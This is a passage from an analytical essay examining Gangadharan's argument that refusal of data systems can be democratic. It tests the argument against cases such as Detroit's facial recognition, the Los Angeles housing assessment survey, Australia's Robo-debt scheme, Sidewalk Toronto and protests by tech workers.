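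The campaign supports Gangadharan's claim that refusal can be democratic, but it fits less well with her description of refusal as self-exclusion. The Coalition's members refused the programmes by taking part in the institutions that governed them. They attended public meetings, used public records law and went to court. Gangadharan calls this "a type of digital citizenship", and she acknowledges that some people will think it sets a high standard. The campaign took years of work, and it ended two programmes but not data-driven policing as a whole. The audit did not cover a third data-driven tool, the Suspicious Activity Program.

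### Facial recognition in Detroit

At the Data & Society launch, Gangadharan said that the 2021 chapter's empirical focus was mostly on Detroit. She said she had been optimistic about resistance to facial recognition in the city, and possibly across Michigan, when work on the book began about three years earlier. By the launch, the police and politicians had pushed back, and she expected a long struggle that was "going to be really tough".

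People in Detroit opposed police use of facial recognition. The Detroit Community Technology Project's *Data Justice* page offers the collective's manual as a resource and recommends an article called "Defending Black Lives Means Banning Facial Recognition". But the police kept the technology, and the main change since then has been to the rules for using it. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Under the settlement, officers may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years, so they are still enforceable in 2026.

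This is a real protection, but Gangadharan considers this kind of repair insufficient. Residents who object to facial recognition altogether still have no way to keep their own faces out of it. The protection also came from a lawsuit by a man who had already been harmed, so it is weak evidence that collective refusal works. The outcomes in the two cities suggest that organised opposition can help end a police programme, especially one whose value the police cannot demonstrate, but that it can also fail.

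### The Ocado depot in London

Gangadharan found a more encouraging case in the dispute over Ocado's depot, in which the council and a court had sided with the residents. In her Responsible Data post, she writes that the company planned to handle thousands of orders there, which would have sent hundreds of delivery trucks through the area every day. Residents worried about noise, light and air pollution. She saw in them the same "fighting response" that she had seen in the interviews in American cities.

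The comparison is a little strained. The residents objected to traffic and pollution, and they might have opposed a furniture warehouse just as strongly. Nobody in this dispute was refusing to let Ocado collect or use their data, even if it is a technology company. The residents also had an advantage over Jill, Bebop and Mika, because Ocado needed planning permission for its depot, which the council could revoke.

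## Who can refuse, whose refusal counts and when it comes too late

The most serious objection to Gangadharan's position is probably that the people most harmed by data systems often have the most to lose by refusing them. A public housing tenant like Mika might lose a home by refusing the annual review, whereas the residents who opposed Ocado's depot risked very little. Others raised this objection, including an audience member at the book's launch. Gangadharan herself raised three more: refusal seems to license anti-vaccine groups, it often arrives too late, and companies can absorb it. Communities also disagree among themselves, which complicates her appeal to collective refusal.

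### The cost of refusing

The questioner at the Data & Society launch asked who can refuse and what they need before they can. The Coordinated Entry System in Los Angeles shows why this matters. According to the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority's page *About CES*, staff add homeless people's details to a database shared by service providers, assess their needs and decide who has priority for limited housing. Since 2013 the federal housing department has required recipients of certain grants to use such a system.

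For years the adult assessment was a survey scored out of 17. As The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) explains, it asked applicants whether they shared needles, owed money or had recently been beaten. A higher score meant that an applicant was more vulnerable and should be higher in the queue. The instructions told case managers not to volunteer the score or how it worked, so applicants could not know how an answer affected their score.

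Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter on skid row, scored too low on a survey to get housing, and her case manager could not tell her why. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more, and spoke more openly about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment. If she had refused to answer those questions as an affront to her dignity, she might still have been in the shelter.

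Even partial refusal may lower an applicant's priority for housing. The Markup analysed more than 130,000 surveys and found that in 2021, 67 percent of white applicants under 25 scored high enough for the top priority group, against 56 percent of Latino and 46 percent of Black applicants. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, suggested that stigmatising questions may make Black people more hesitant to describe their dealings with doctors and police. If so, applicants who withheld information out of caution lost priority as a result. The effect on housing itself is less clear, because buildings have their own entry criteria and case managers can request exceptions. A 2018 report by the housing authority found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes.

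The survey has since changed. Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a flyer for sessions in April 2026, describes a 19-item replacement for adults, but the new survey is still meant to assess how vulnerable a person is. The City of San Francisco's *Coordinated Entry Client Bill of Rights* lets people decline any assessment question. A similar right in Los Angeles would help little if unanswered questions earned no points.

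The housing shortage makes all of this worse. One worker who matches applicants to homes told The Markup that some case managers were notorious for giving everyone a 17. They were arguably refusing the system on their clients' behalf, but every inflated score pushes another homeless person down the list. The supply of housing could also shrink. In June 2026 the federal housing department announced that it would suspend all funding to the authority. That funding was helping to house, shelter or serve 7,545 households, according to LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026).

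Gangadharan called the audience's question "really tough" and conceded that nobody could home-school a child during the pandemic without reliable broadband. But she thought researchers too often study people with little access only to show that they need more. She also thought others could learn from how these communities already meet their own needs.

That is a good reason to study how people manage without a service, but it does not help the homeless applicant, because neighbours who can lend money or look after children cannot supply thousands of apartments. Gangadharan's better reply is that people lack a real right of refusal if refusing brings a ruinous penalty. This answers the charge that she blames people who comply, but it still leaves them with nothing to do until institutions provide an alternative.

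In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) ask what refusal could mean in welfare services. Their hardest case is Robo-debt, an automated Australian scheme that averaged people's income to calculate supposed welfare overpayments. Recipients had to prove they did not owe the money. If they ignored the demand, the government could take the money from their income or send private debt collectors, and it recovered money from some former claimants during their appeals. The scheme eventually proved unlawful, but James and colleagues conclude that people found it impossible to refuse debt recovery while it ran.

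They therefore look to people with more power to refuse on claimants' behalf, such as programmers, welfare staff and local governments. In Sweden, for instance, strikes by workers ended plans to automate decisions about social benefits. This seems the most promising way to reduce the risks of refusing, because a union member on strike risks less than a claimant who stops answering letters. But James and colleagues had not yet found widespread collective refusal in welfare provision. They also insist that refusal is more than a request for opt-out clauses. That is reasonable as theory, but an opt-out could help homeless applicants a lot if it let them keep their place in the queue.

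In *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues give two further reasons why people may need help to refuse. One contributor, Ana Pop Stefanija, asked 47 people to keep diaries as they tried to find out what social media platforms knew about them. They found the work slow, and making a request and reading the files they received took almost expert knowledge. One participant wrote, "What could I have done: Refused?"

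Another contributor, Fieke Jansen, studied Amsterdam's Top400, a crime prevention scheme for children and young adults. A data model picked out 125 of them who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. The city advised officials not to mention the algorithm when parents asked why their child was on the list. Mothers feared that speaking publicly would bring more stigma and reprisals, so a filmmaker, a human rights lawyer and Jansen began investigating together. Outsiders like these can take on some of the risk, but then the people the system harms depend on someone else deciding to help.

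### Disagreement within a community

Even when a group is able to refuse a service, some of its members may want it. James and colleagues discuss LinkNYC, a network of kiosks that replaced New York's payphones. Its promoters promised free, fast wi-fi to poorer neighbourhoods, while one critic argued that the real aim was to collect and sell data about users. If a neighbourhood group got the kiosks removed, residents with broadband at home would lose almost nothing, but someone who used a kiosk to apply for jobs would lose their connection. The poorest residents could then be harmed by a refusal that better-off neighbours had chosen for them.

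Gangadharan came close to raising this objection at the launch, when she said she does not support "only a communitarian understanding" of democracy. Presumably she meant a community's wishes should not always override those of its members. She did not say whose wishes should prevail in a conflict, or who may speak for a community.

Her definition of refusal helps with some conflicts. If refusing means rejecting the terms of a service, the group could demand wi-fi without tracking and leave everyone better off. This works when a company can separate the service from the data collection, perhaps with public money replacing the lost income. It does not work for facial recognition, because the police cannot search for a face without processing faces.

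Sidewalk Toronto illustrates the problem of who speaks for whom. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, launched plans for a waterfront district with sensors in its public spaces. About 30 residents started the #BlockSidewalk campaign, which grew to more than 1,000 people and many organisations. The company withdrew in May 2020, citing business concerns related to the pandemic. James and colleagues write that even a fully transparent and accessible project would not have given residents the city they wanted. They may be right, but a campaign of that size cannot show what residents wanted in a city of nearly three million.

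People who join in a refusal may also be refusing different things. In *AI refusal*, the introduction to a special journal issue, Lynch and Dekeyser (2026) make it a central question what people refuse when they refuse AI. They treat AI as both a technology and a cultural regime whose supporters and opponents also fight over art, identity and knowledge. People encounter AI differently depending on who and where they are, so their objections may differ too. In Toronto, the campaign objected to privatisation and corporate control as much as to the loss of privacy, so stronger privacy rules could have satisfied some opponents but not others.

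A reasonable answer is that a group may demand a refusal on its own authority, but a body accountable to everyone should decide. The disputes over LASER and the Ocado depot ended roughly this way. But an ordinary majority is not enough, since voters across a city could approve cameras for a neighbourhood where few of them live. The people who would live under a system should have extra weight, and Gangadharan's emphasis on marginalised groups supports this. She has yet to explain how much weight, or what to do when those people disagree.

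### Anti-vaccine groups and attacks on phone masts

Gangadharan raised the next objection in a keynote at the 2024 Association of Internet Researchers conference in Sheffield. According to a conference blogger's account, *Technological Refusal and the Coming Quantum Internet*, she asked whether supporters of refusal also align themselves with populists and angry mobs, such as anti-vaccine groups that attack telecommunications equipment.

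The comparison is uncomfortable because such groups can fit her argument quite well. They distrust powerful institutions and often feel that nobody listens to them. They meet in their own spaces, work out what they think and press their views on the wider public. A critic could ask why this would make refusal democratic in Detroit but not at an anti-vaccine rally.

According to the blogger, Gangadharan answered that populism seeks to create division and assert supremacy, while other kinds of technological disobedience need not. She also proposed treating refusal as a normative concept as well as an empirical one. A researcher could then use the term to judge actions as well as describe them, and would not have to stretch it to cover violent groups.

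The part about supremacy gives a usable test for some cases. A movement that opposes a database because it wants to keep another ethnic group down clearly fails that test. But parents who refuse a vaccine because they distrust drug companies are not claiming to be superior to anyone, nor is someone who burns down a phone mast because they think it makes people ill. The part about division is even less useful, since almost every campaign divides people. The Los Angeles police could easily have said that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition was divisive.

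Motives do not settle the matter either. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, summarises a report by Simsek and Yasar (2025) on opposition to AI. It compares resistance to civil disobedience because both reflect a principled commitment to ethical, legal or democratic norms that people believe are under threat. Many opponents of vaccines would also sincerely say that they are defending such norms.

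A better test is how a refusal affects other people. Someone who burns a phone mast cuts off the neighbours' phones, and someone who refuses a vaccine may infect others, but a person who keeps their own name out of a marketing database harms hardly anyone. This test also applies to refusals Gangadharan supports. Ending a predictive policing programme could lead to more deaths if the programme prevented shootings, so its opponents would have to show that it did not work or that its harms were worse. They had a good case in Los Angeles, where the inspector general could not determine whether PredPol was effective.

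Treating refusal as a normative concept also risks making "refusal can be democratic" true by definition, because only good refusals would count as refusal. We would then learn nothing about Detroit from the claim. Gangadharan can avoid this by using the broad sense of refusal to describe what people do, then giving separate reasons for approving of some of it. A blogger's summary may well leave out reasons she gave in the keynote.

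### Refusing too late

In the same keynote, Gangadharan said that refusal often comes after a technology is already established. Her example was the algorithmic surveillance that France introduced in public spaces around the Paris Olympics, which was likely to outlast the event. According to the blogger, she said that campaigns against such systems are often too little and too late, and that late refusals may still matter but do not change the underlying situation.

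Late refusal seems hard to avoid because people usually learn that a system is harmful by living with it. By then, an institution has signed contracts, trained staff and closed the old office. Earlier, opponents can only predict harm, and officials can dismiss their predictions as speculation. Gangadharan's evidence comes from people who had already lost jobs or homes.

But she overstates the point. The Los Angeles police ended LASER eight years after it began. James and colleagues cite research on why governments cancelled algorithms. A recurring factor was that officials had not consulted the public, especially the people affected, before introducing the systems. So refusal can succeed after a system is in use, even if it cannot undo the harm already done.

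HIIG reports protests against the environmental impacts of data centres. The example is not Gangadharan's, but her point can be applied to it. Opponents who act before construction begins are early enough to make a difference, but they may object to a data centre's environmental impact without refusing the data systems inside.

Gangadharan proposes starting much earlier, with quantum computing. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a quantum internet would connect them. She had already urged the launch audience in 2021 to discuss it "now". In the blogger's account of the keynote, she warned that quantum computers would make it much easier to break conventional encryption. Institutions would then use quantum encryption for whatever they considered highly sensitive and leave everything else less secure. This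 may worry her because a bank's records might get the stronger protection when a welfare claimant's did not. Governments, companies and armed forces were already investing, much as they did in the early internet.

Her remedy is for computer scientists to build "reflexivity", or self-criticism, into their field. Developers would work with internet researchers to explore how quantum computing can fail, and would demonstrate its flaws from within instead of only describing them from outside. This would need new institutional settings, because lone critics inside a field often leave it. According to the blogger, she thinks such reflexivity counts as refusal when it comes from within computing.

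This stretches the word "refusal" too far. Developers who look for flaws in their own designs are doing careful engineering, and most of them will want to fix what they find. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), which challenges the idea that AI is inevitable, treats refusing and reimagining as separate things opponents do, and Gangadharan's proposal sounds much more like reimagining. It would become refusal if the people involved could decide that an application should not go ahead and funders had to respect that decision.

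The proposal is also hard to reconcile with her complaint that repairs leave power with technical elites. Engineers and academics would do the early work, and the people a quantum internet might harm would have no obvious role, because they do not yet know it might harm them. The proposal is still a sensible precaution, because people will find it easier to refuse a system later if developers expose its weaknesses before governments depend on it.

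### Participatory AI and protests by tech workers

Companies sometimes adopt the language of refusal instead of resisting it. At the launch, Gangadharan was worried about "participatory AI", in which a company invites the public to help design its systems. A company could hold workshops, accept some suggestions and still release the product it had always planned. If residents then objected, it could reply that they had taken part.

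She acknowledged that some people in the industry do really good work, but complained that these efforts draw energy and attention away from communities trying to gain a say over the technology in their schools and police departments. This is plausible, since a volunteer who spends an evening at a company's workshop cannot spend it at a public meeting. She offered no way to tell good participation from bad, but James and colleagues point to one in the work of the Design Justice Network, which wants the people most affected to take part in every stage of design and to be able to say no. By that standard, a workshop where participants can change the colour of an app but not cancel it gives them no power to refuse.

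James and colleagues also worry that companies and governments could co-opt refusal more subtly, by offering everyone a way to decline and then dismissing any complaint on the grounds that people could "just say no". Crooks and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest such an offer might mean little. Researchers asked 543 undergraduates and 500 older adults to sign up to a fake social network with absurd clauses hidden in its terms. About 93 percent of the students agreed to hand over their first-born child, and 83 percent of the older adults agreed to give up a kidney or another organ. Nearly all could have refused, but most had not opened the privacy policy.

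Gangadharan also has doubts about protesters within the industry. At the launch, she called it "genuinely exciting" that well-paid workers were challenging Project Maven and Amazon's contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. But in the University of Washington abstract, she questioned the "through line" between such protests and refusal by marginalised people.

She was right to question the connection between these two kinds of refusal. An engineer who walks out refuses to help build a system, while a homeless applicant refuses to be assessed by one. The engineer may put a career at risk but can probably find another job. The two may not even want the same thing, since an engineer who objects to military work might be willing to build software for a welfare office. Unlike applicants, though, engineers can stop a system before it is used on anyone. The connection is strongest when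 workers consult the people a system would affect and act on what they ask for. A walkout by workers who ignore those people is still a protest, but it gives little support to Gangadharan's claim that refusal gives marginalised groups more power.

Simsek and Yasar are more relaxed about institutions absorbing resistance. Their report covers areas from medical AI to border control and traces opposition to concerns about jobs and the economy, ethics, safety, democracy and the environment. According to HIIG's summary, they want policymakers to treat resistance as a contribution to governing AI rather than an obstacle. Their examples include the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems, such as deliberately manipulative ones, and the 148-day Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which writers demanded contractual limits on the use of AI.

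Gangadharan could accept much of this, since she also wants refusal to change how institutions govern technology. But officials may welcome resistance as useful feedback and then proceed anyway, so the people who refused need something they can enforce. Writers can hold a studio to a contract, and regulators can enforce a ban, but a resident who attends a participatory AI workshop usually gets nothing enforceable.
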